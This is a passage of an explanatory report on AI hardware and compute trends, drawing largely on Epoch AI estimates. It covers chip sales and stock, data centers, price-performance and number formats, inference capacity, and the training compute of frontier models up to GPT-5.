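Epoch AI calls the further slowdown since 2024 statistically insignificant, and it is hard to confirm because quarterly data for the period provide only about a dozen points. Nvidia had started shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter, so some customers may have been waiting for it. The doubling of TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 is evidence against a slowdown, although it covers only one quarter and one supplier.

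Companies' fiscal calendars make short-term changes even harder to see. Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters do, and Broadcom's end on other dates. Epoch AI converts them to calendar quarters by assuming that each company sold chips at a constant rate within each period. This assumption has little effect on measured growth over several years, but it blurs the start of a boom or slowdown.

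After a surge in sales, the total stock of chips can grow faster than quarterly sales for a while, because the older stock is so small. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount added was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. If sales kept growing at a steady rate, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too.

### Data centers, customs records, components and electricity

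The estimates so far come mostly from financial accounts. Researchers can also compare the sales figures with evidence from data center buildings, cross-border shipments, the use of scarce parts, and power consumption.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database that uses satellite images and building permits to track construction and estimate each site's power and computing capacity. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI is 80 percent confident that a typical site's true capacity is within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate. Statements from owners can narrow that range. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 in October and planned to reach 1 million by the end of the year.

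Such sites mainly give a lower limit on how many chips have been made, since companies can't install chips that don't exist. For Trainium2, the lower limit of about 1 million chips at Amazon's two sites held up well, but Epoch AI's guess at how many were elsewhere was wrong. The worldwide limit is weak because more than half of the estimated computing power is at sites the database does not cover.

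An earlier dataset covered even less. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that its list of large machines captured 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. That share comes from comparing the list with estimates of chip production and sales, so it cannot be used to check those estimates. The paper also found that the performance of the leading machines had doubled every nine months. Chip sales have recently grown at the same pace, but the largest machines can grow at a different rate from total capacity, so the match only mildly supports the sales estimates.

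The largest known AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when a Google site in Papillion held it with 80,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle took the record in June 2025 with 300,000, and Epoch AI later put that site at about 700,000. If the trend continued, the record would reach roughly 1 million in autumn 2026, but this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for Colossus 2.

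The power record has grown more slowly, doubling every 10 months since mid-2024. This is expected, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The two growth rates imply that computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has risen by about 40 percent a year.

Customs records are better for showing where chips went than how many there are. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs and domestic production data, that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. The Federal Reserve (2026) also publishes a monthly series of the world's AI-related imports. Its staff took their figures for Chinese computing capacity from Epoch AI and warn that these are lower bounds because so little information about Chinese systems is available.

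Smuggling mostly affects estimates of each country's share of AI chips, because Nvidia's revenue includes a chip wherever it ends up. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's separate estimate of smuggling, based mainly on criminal indictments and journalism, is somewhat higher than estimates by the research groups CNAS and ChinaTalk, although the ranges overlap.

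The supply of components limits how many chips companies could have made. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly, and a packaging process called CoWoS, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI multiplied its estimated chip numbers for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD by the parts each chip requires, and added chips made but not sold. It found that the four companies used about 90 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and 87 percent of the CoWoS capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

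This comparison uses the sales estimates as an input, so it can't confirm them independently, but it could have shown that they were too high. If the four companies had made 20 percent more chips than Epoch AI thinks, they would have needed about 108 percent of the available memory. The supply figures are uncertain too, because they come from memory makers' statements, analysts' market shares and industry reports of packaging capacity, but they are probably good enough to rule out a world total, say, 50 percent higher. TSMC's chief executive has said that packaging capacity was sold out through 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a much lower total.

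One part of the component estimate, the cost of making a chip, can be checked separately. After the US government restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, Nvidia reduced the value of its unsold stock by $1.9 billion. Dividing that by the estimated cost of making an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range as in independent reports. The match supports Epoch AI's cost estimates, at least for the H20.

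Epoch AI estimates that by January 2026 the chips it tracks would have drawn over 10 gigawatts at full power, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Servers, cooling and other data center equipment roughly double that, to more than 20 gigawatts worldwide. These figures can't confirm the chip count, because Epoch AI calculated them by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power. An independent test would need measured electricity use, with AI chips separated from the ordinary servers that often share their buildings.

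### Chips sold, installed and used

Epoch AI's sales figures are meant to count chips that customers have received, whether or not they are running. A delivered chip may sit unused until it has a building, a power connection or the rest of its server. Some finished chips have not reached a customer. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably intended to sell in China. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but this can't matter much yet, because all the chips in its data from before 2024 amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, around a tenth of the January 2026 total.

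Who owns AI chips is better documented than who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But most developers of the leading models rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. For example, SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data center, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, and estimates of the chips located in China don't include that capacity.

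OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its computing capacity over time. It reported the figures in units of electrical power, and Epoch AI converted them into H100-equivalents.

| End of year | OpenAI's disclosed capacity (gigawatts) | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million |

The estimates imply 17-fold growth in two years, but disclosed power grew only about 9.5-fold. The rest comes from assuming that each watt delivered about 1.7 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as it had two years earlier. That is plausible given how quickly chips have improved, but OpenAI has not published the mix of chips it uses. The power growth is also uncertain because of rounding. If the 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 stands for anything between 0.15 and 0.25, power could have grown by as little as 8 times or as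 much as 13 times.

On these figures, OpenAI used roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Estimates for its rivals rest on less evidence. Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers, and even for Amazon's Trainium2, Epoch AI calls the assumption that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of the chips a "rough guess". Applied to Amazon's total of 1.4 million, that range gives 840,000 to 1.26 million chips. Companies such as Google present a different problem, because they own their chips but divide them among research, their own products and outside customers.

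Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the industry as a whole, but says it has too little evidence to fit stable trends. OpenAI forecasts internally that its power capacity will be in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of that year, it will have grown about 2.5 times a year from 2025, compared with about 3 times a year over the previous two years.

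## How much computing performance a dollar buys

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each year can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more computing. Price-performance is the rated computing performance per dollar of chip price, usually adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI's estimates of its growth range from about 26 to 49 percent a year, depending on which chips they cover, how they rate performance and whose price they use.

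### What the average dollar has bought since 2023

Epoch AI's 2026 series combines its chip sales estimates with an estimated price for each chip. For every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it applies this formula:

price-performance = (rated performance × units sold, added up over all chips) ÷ (price × units sold, added up over all chips)

The result is an average weighted by the money spent on each chip. The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

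Epoch AI rates a chip by multiplying its peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second gets the same rating as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Chips usually run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so using shorter numbers normally doesn't raise a chip's rating.

A line fitted to the twelve quarters rises 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval is 36 to 66 percent a year. Without the inflation adjustment, the rate is 45 percent.

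Price-performance rose by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table shows price-performance in selected quarters, calculated from Epoch AI's figures for each chip. A value of 1 is the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Average price-performance |
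|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, first | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| 2024, second | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| 2024, fourth | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| 2025, first | 42.0 | 47% | 1.60 |
| 2025, second | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| 2025, third | 50.9 | 72% | 2.27 |
| 2025, fourth | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Nvidia's pricing helps explain the flat period. The H100 was much faster than the A100 it replaced but also much more expensive, so in early 2023 it offered only about 27 percent more performance per dollar. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, also called the H100's gain poor because of the price increase. They compared the total cost of owning the chips, not just the purchase price, and wrote before Epoch AI published its series.

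A single yearly rate describes this pattern poorly. Price-performance rose 2.5-fold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, or about 40 percent a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series was nearly flat at both ends and rose sharply in between. Price-performance rose only about 2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell already made up most spending and further switching to it could add little.

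The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty too. Epoch AI calculated it by repeatedly resampling the twelve quarters, but neighboring quarters contain mostly the same chips. Nearly all the growth comes from one change of chip generation, which is weak evidence for a long-term rate.

### More money or better chips

Based on Epoch AI's figures, spending on the chips in the series rose 1.6-fold, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, while computing performance per dollar rose 1.9-fold. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives a 3.1-fold rise in the computing performance sold.

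| Change | Spending | Price-performance | Computing performance sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1× | 1.2× | 3.8× |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 3.1× |

Higher spending accounted for most of the growth in AI computing in 2024, while better performance per dollar accounted for slightly more than half of it in 2025. Someone who looks at only one of these years could therefore misjudge how much of the growth comes from companies spending more and how much comes from better chips.

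Multiplying price-performance by the money spent does not check any of these numbers, because Epoch AI calculated price-performance by dividing the performance sold by the money spent. The three columns would agree even if Epoch AI had the wrong number of chips.

The spending column has some outside support, because Nvidia's reported AI sales have grown by about 70 percent a year since 2023. Price-performance has no comparable record in company accounts and depends on the estimated prices.

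### Averages over chip models

In older estimates, each chip model is one data point, regardless of how many were sold. In a 2022 study, Epoch AI collected the prices and 32-bit speeds of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including cards made for video games. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent confidence interval: 2.24 to 2.72 years).

The study also fitted trends to two smaller groups of GPUs. Among 26 GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster growth came from researchers buying better GPUs over time, not from faster technical progress. Among the 57 GPUs with the best price-performance in the month of their release, the doubling time was 2.95 years.

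Epoch AI's current hardware database also records each chip's release price. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations since the early 2010s, and that Blackwell continues this pattern.

| What the estimate averages | Period | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on AI chips | 2023–2025 | 1.7 | 49% |
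| All GPU models in the 2022 study | 2006–2021 | 2.46 | 33% |
| GPU models used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | 2.07 | 40% |
| GPU models with the best price-performance | 2006–2021 | 2.95 | 26% |
| AI chip generations | since the early 2010s | about 2.5 | about 32% |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, which implies that performance per dollar rose by about 33 percent a year. This is close to the rate for chip models.

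The 2022 study called a doubling time below two years implausible given its data. The newer estimate is 1.7 years, but its interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years includes two years. It also covers a short period in which buyers switched most of their purchases to a new generation of hardware. The slower rates are based on a decade or more of data and are probably a better guide to long-term technical progress. The sales-based series is a better measure of how much computing power companies got for their money in 2025.

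A sales-based average can also change without any new technology. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, offered about a third of an H100's performance per dollar. It accounted for 11 percent of spending in the first quarter of 2025 and none in the fourth, after the US government restricted its export. Average price-performance improved by 91 percent from 2024 to 2025, or by a little over 80 percent if the H20 is excluded from both years.

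Comparing two chips avoids the problem of a changing mix. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 200 times the rated performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Epoch AI calculates that it offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar, which means performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year over nine years. This matches the rate for 2023 to 2025 only by coincidence, since the calculation uses just two chips and covers a much longer period. The result also depends heavily on how one counts an operation.

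### How number formats change the trend

Newer AI chips have become faster mainly at calculations with numbers stored in fewer bits, but Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) shows Epoch AI's data for 32-bit calculations. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B200 performs 62 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, slightly fewer than the H100's 67 trillion. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit operations. A chart of 32-bit performance would therefore show no gain in speed from the B200, even though AI developers were eager to buy it.

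The choice of format changes the comparison between the GB300 and the P100 even more. The table uses a price ratio of 5.5 throughout.

| How performance is rated | GB300 compared with P100 | Performance per dollar compared with P100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | about 9× | about 1.6× |
| 16-bit operations | about 130× | about 24× |
| Epoch AI's rating (operations × bits) | about 200× | about 37× |

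The 200-fold figure apparently comes from the GB300's speed in 4-bit operations. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* puts the GB300 at 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell chip. Epoch AI lists the two as equally fast in 16-bit operations. Multiplying by the number of bits does not cancel the advantage of the shorter format here, because Nvidia increased 4-bit speed without increasing 16-bit speed.

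The difference affects the main series because the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending in the last quarter of 2025. Its price-performance is about 1.3 times that of the GB200, according to Epoch AI's figures. But a developer training a model with 16-bit numbers would pay more per chip and get no extra rated speed.

Rating the GB300 at two-thirds of its listed performance removes the 4-bit advantage and lowers the fitted growth rate for 2023 to 2025 from 49 percent to about 40 percent a year. Growth in the performance sold from 2024 to 2025 falls from 3.1-fold to 2.7-fold, which matches Epoch AI's published figure for newly installed computing power. Epoch AI measures that figure in H100-equivalents, which it bases on 8-bit operations, so the number format is the most likely reason for the gap between 2.7 and 3.1. The match doesn't confirm the number of chips, because both figures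 come from the same sales estimates.

Even simple comparisons can mix number formats. *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and provides 17 times the computation per dollar. At that price, being about 52 times as fast in 16-bit operations gives the H100 only about 9 times as much computation per dollar. The higher figure probably compares 8-bit operations on the H100 with 16-bit operations on the P100, which would double the result.

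AI developers have gained from learning to train and run models with shorter, less precise numbers. Epoch AI thinks they had captured most of the easy gains by 2025, since common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little or no room to shrink further. Forecasters who extend past growth should not assume another such improvement.

### Which price

Most AI chips have no public list price, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers were paying when each chip began shipping in volume. For Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, it uses reported transactions, order values and statements by executives. It assumes the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 but keeps the price of every other chip constant before adjusting for inflation. The series therefore misses later discounts on those chips and differences between what large and small customers pay.

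If the number of chips is also calculated by dividing revenue by price, an error in the price affects the result twice. If Blackwell chips cost 12 percent more than Epoch AI assumes, the B200 would be near the top of its estimated price range. Nvidia's recorded revenue would then correspond to fewer chips, and each dollar would have bought less performance. The improvement in performance per dollar from 2024 to 2025 would fall from 91 percent to about 80 percent.

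Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centers, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners as the price of those chips. Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin, which is usually higher than the partners' margins. At these prices, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. Part of that gap comes from Nvidia's profit rather than a difference in technology.

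Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 accounted for about 7 percent of spending in 2025 but about 18 percent of rated performance. The series uses procurement cost, which is the right price for measuring how much performance Google gets per dollar. It excludes the margin that outside customers pay Google when they rent a TPU.

Google has begun selling TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic. Epoch AI plans to use the average price paid by all TPU customers once those sales enter its data. The TPU's measured price-performance could then fall without any change to the chip.

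All these prices cover only the chip or the module that holds it, and exclude the rest of the server, the networking equipment and the building. This distorts the growth rate if the excluded items' share of the total cost changes. For example, the cost of networking equipment in Blackwell racks may not fall as fast as the cost of computing.

Rental prices matter more to the many AI developers who don't own their chips. They moved against the trend in early 2026, when the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent, so a dollar rented about 23 percent less computing on the same chip. Developers who had already signed long contracts may have avoided the increase.

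Rental and purchase prices can move in opposite directions because rents depend on how scarce chips are at the time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, argued that demand was growing faster than supply and that this would raise the price of using the most capable models. The purchase-price series ends in December 2025, before rents rose, so its 49 percent growth rate is not evidence that renting an H100 became cheaper during 2026.

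### Rated performance and useful work

How much of its rated speed a chip achieves depends on its design, the software and the task, and can differ even between two chips of the same generation. Changes in this fraction can therefore distort the growth rate of price-performance.

SemiAnalysis tested the GB200 and GB300 by running a large DeepSeek model on them. It estimated the total cost of owning and operating them at $2.21 per chip-hour for the GB200 and $2.65 for the GB300, which is 20 percent more. The GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed, so based on its specifications, one would expect it to do at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. In the most favorable case, SemiAnalysis measured 2.31 times as much.

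SemiAnalysis attributes the difference mainly to memory. The GB300's larger memory let engineers split the model across chips in a more efficient way that did not fit on the GB200. A small increase in memory can therefore raise output a lot if it makes room for a more efficient arrangement. Other models and settings would give different results, so 2.31 is not a general correction to the price-performance series.

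Memory is especially important for AI agents, which build up long histories as they work through a task. A chip can store the results of processing that history and reuse them at each step, so each new step requires little arithmetic. But the stored results take up a lot of memory, and SemiAnalysis notes that systems must often move them quickly between machines. Memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The price-performance formula includes the cost of this memory in a chip's price but counts only arithmetic as performance.

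Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index tries to account for this by estimating how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, based on its memory, communication speed and arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) uses the index to calculate that the agent capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their rated 8-bit performance grew 2.6-fold.

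These growth rates are for the total stock of chips, not performance per dollar, but they still show how much a measure based only on arithmetic can miss. The Russian technology report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the index's assumed task, in which a model has already stored a history of 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) and processes about 1,000 new ones. For this task, the index gives a GB300 eight times the capacity of an H200, a late Hopper chip, although the GB300's rated 16-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high.

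Nvidia's Blackwell chips therefore make up about 73 percent of the stock's estimated agent capacity, but only half of its rated computing power. Blackwell's advantage would probably be smaller on a task with shorter histories, which would depend less on memory.

The 90 percent confidence interval for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about the number and types of chips companies had received, not errors in the index itself. When Epoch AI compared the index with measurements on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, the GB300 processed only about half as much as predicted. If older chips come closer to their predicted capacity than the GB300 does, growth was slower than 4.6-fold.

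Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the total stock grew by a larger multiple. The gain per chip from the GB300 to Nvidia's next generation, the Vera Rubin VR200, also looks smaller on the index, at about 2.2 times.

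## The training compute of the largest models

Chip sales and data center surveys show how much computing the AI industry can do, but not how much goes into any one model, so outsiders have to estimate each model's compute separately. Developers of open models often publish enough for a good estimate, but companies with closed models, which customers can use but not download, usually publish very little.

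### Estimating an open model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is an easy case because Meta disclosed its size and the amount of text used to train it. It has 405 billion parameters and processed about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, so the standard formula gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own total is the same, and Epoch AI lists this figure among its high-precision estimates.

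The other method starts from the hardware. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent utilization it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run the size of Llama's takes about 27 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 111 days. Someone who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization would overestimate the compute by a third if the true figure was 30 percent, and underestimate it by a fifth if it was 50 percent. Both errors are small compared with the growth in the largest models' training compute, which is several-fold a year.

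The short formula is less accurate for small models. The first transformer, a 2017 model whose design underlies nearly all current language models, had about 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion pieces of text in training. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but Epoch AI gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ by counting the operations in each layer. Most of the difference comes from about 60 million parameters in look-up tables, which turn words into lists of numbers and need almost no arithmetic. In a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters.

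Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, a design called mixture of experts. Only these active parameters count in the formula, so an outsider who knows such a model's total size but not its active share can overestimate its training compute several-fold.

### What outsiders guess about closed models

The public evidence on GPT-4's training compute comes from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites data analyzed by SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so 25,000 of them running at full rated speed for 95 days would perform about 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a believable 31 percent utilization.

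The ranges are wider for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The number of chips comes from an outside estimate and satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. At 40 percent utilization, the low values give 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high values give 5.6 × 10²⁶.

Sometimes the only evidence of a model's training compute is what the company says about cost. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). From this, Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶.

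If even that much is missing, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. It checked this method on models whose compute was known, by hiding the known values and estimating them from the models' scores. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The method put the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 times its true compute and Llama 3.1 405B at about two-thirds of its true compute.

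Epoch AI originally estimated GPT-4.5's training compute from test scores too, and that estimate has since risen about sixfold. The table compares Epoch's mid-2025 list with a later edition of its database, which the website *Power & grid demand* reproduces.

| Model | Estimate in mid-2025 (FLOP) | Later estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | about 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 3 × 10²⁶ |
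| GPT-5 | none | about 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | none | about 5 × 10²⁶ |

The later figure for GPT-4.5 is within the range that the hardware evidence gives, and the earlier one is below that range. Analysts who judge a model's size by its scores will underestimate it if the model performs poorly for its compute, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

Even the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in the table, depends heavily on statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague". Epoch AI started from what it knew about Grok 3, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. To perform the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have needed to run at 57 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, above the typical range of 30 to 50 percent. xAI may have done part of the training with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast.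 If it didn't, the estimate of either FLOP or H100-hours is probably somewhat off.

### The trend up to 2024

Epoch AI published its most detailed analysis of the trend in 2024, using models released up to May of that year. The table gives its main results and the rate Epoch AI currently quotes for leading language models. "Notable" models are those that advanced the state of the art, had over 1,000 citations, were widely used or mattered historically.

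| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
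| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| Leading language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 |

The first two rows have similar central estimates but very different intervals. Over the 27 months from February 2022, growth of 1.5 times a year would have raised training compute 2.5-fold, while growth of 11.8 times a year would have raised it about 260-fold. The data for that period alone were therefore compatible with both a sharp slowdown and a huge acceleration. (The 4.4-fold rate in the September 2025 edition of Epoch AI's database is a different result, since it covers the whole period from 2010.)

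The growth rate of 9.5 times a year for language models is accurate, but it is a misleading guide to future growth because language models in 2017 used little training compute compared with the largest AI systems of other kinds. They had caught up by around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and the training compute of the largest language models then grew at about the same pace as that of the largest models overall.

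Growth among the ten largest models also slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tested several curves, and one with a slowdown fit better than steady growth in every random resample of the data. The growth rate after the slowdown is less certain. It is 4.2 times a year if the data exclude AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute, and 3.3 times a year if they include them. If the curve can also jump at the slowdown, the rate without those two systems is 4.8 times a year.

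Epoch AI also checked whether its preferred growth range of 4 to 5 times a year could reproduce known runs. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, growth at that rate would give between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release date, and GPT-4's estimated compute is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The data behind the range included GPT-4, so this is a weak test of how well the range forecasts.

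A fairer test uses only what was known when GPT-3 came out. By then, the training compute of notable models had grown 3.2-fold a year, and that of the ten largest had grown 6.9-fold. Extrapolating those rates would have given between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. That range includes GPT-4's compute, but it spans a factor of about nine even though the extrapolation covers less than three years.

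The database also has gaps, and the latest year tends to be incomplete because Epoch AI adds models some months after their release. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which used the database to forecast how many large models developers would release, left out the 2024 entries for this reason. Missing small models have little effect on the measured growth of the largest training runs, but missing large ones could change it.

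Growth of about 4 to 5 times a year up to early 2024 is well supported. Many of the estimates are direct counts of operations, the series covers 14 years, and different selections of models give similar rates for the period after language models caught up. Nearly all of this evidence is Epoch AI's work, though, so the agreement between rows in the table is not independent confirmation.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

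Developers can increase training compute by using more chips, using faster chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each of these factors grew for the ten largest models since 2018. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 |
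| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 |

The product of these three growth rates is 3.6 times a year, while measured training compute grew 4.2 times a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because it doesn't have all three numbers for every model. For models with all three, the product grows 4.3 times a year. Utilization may also have risen by about 10 percent a year, but that estimate covers only 22 models and Epoch AI left it out.

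On these figures, additional chips account for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

Runs can't keep getting longer at this pace, because a long run commits the developer to the algorithms and chips available when it starts. If the release date is fixed, starting later leaves less time for training but lets the developer use better algorithms and chips. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35, each year of delay makes the same training time 4.05 times as productive. The best length for the run is then 1/ln(4.05) years, or about 8.6 months.

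Epoch AI expects leading training runs to reach that limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, if they can get them.

Chip supply is the more basic limit. The total computing power of new AI chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of that supply doubles annually. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 0.2 percent of what the world's AI chips at the start of 2026 could provide in a year. That share could double about nine times before reaching 100 percent.

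In practice the limit comes much sooner, since no company has access to all those chips and each needs most of its own for experiments and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. From then on, their growth would depend on how fast the world's chip supply grew. To keep growing fourfold, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

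### GPT-5 and the slowdown in 2025

Each new generation of GPT models had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The later database edition puts GPT-5's training compute at about a sixth of GPT-4.5's. With the older estimate for GPT-4.5, the two would be almost equal, so the size of the drop depends on which estimate one uses.

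Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI finding a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the first large pass over text, as on post-training. Reasoning methods that appeared around September 2024 then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

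OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure from competitors such as Anthropic. Chips were also scarce. The old pattern implied a run of roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, which would take about 325,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. OpenAI had an estimated 386,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2024.

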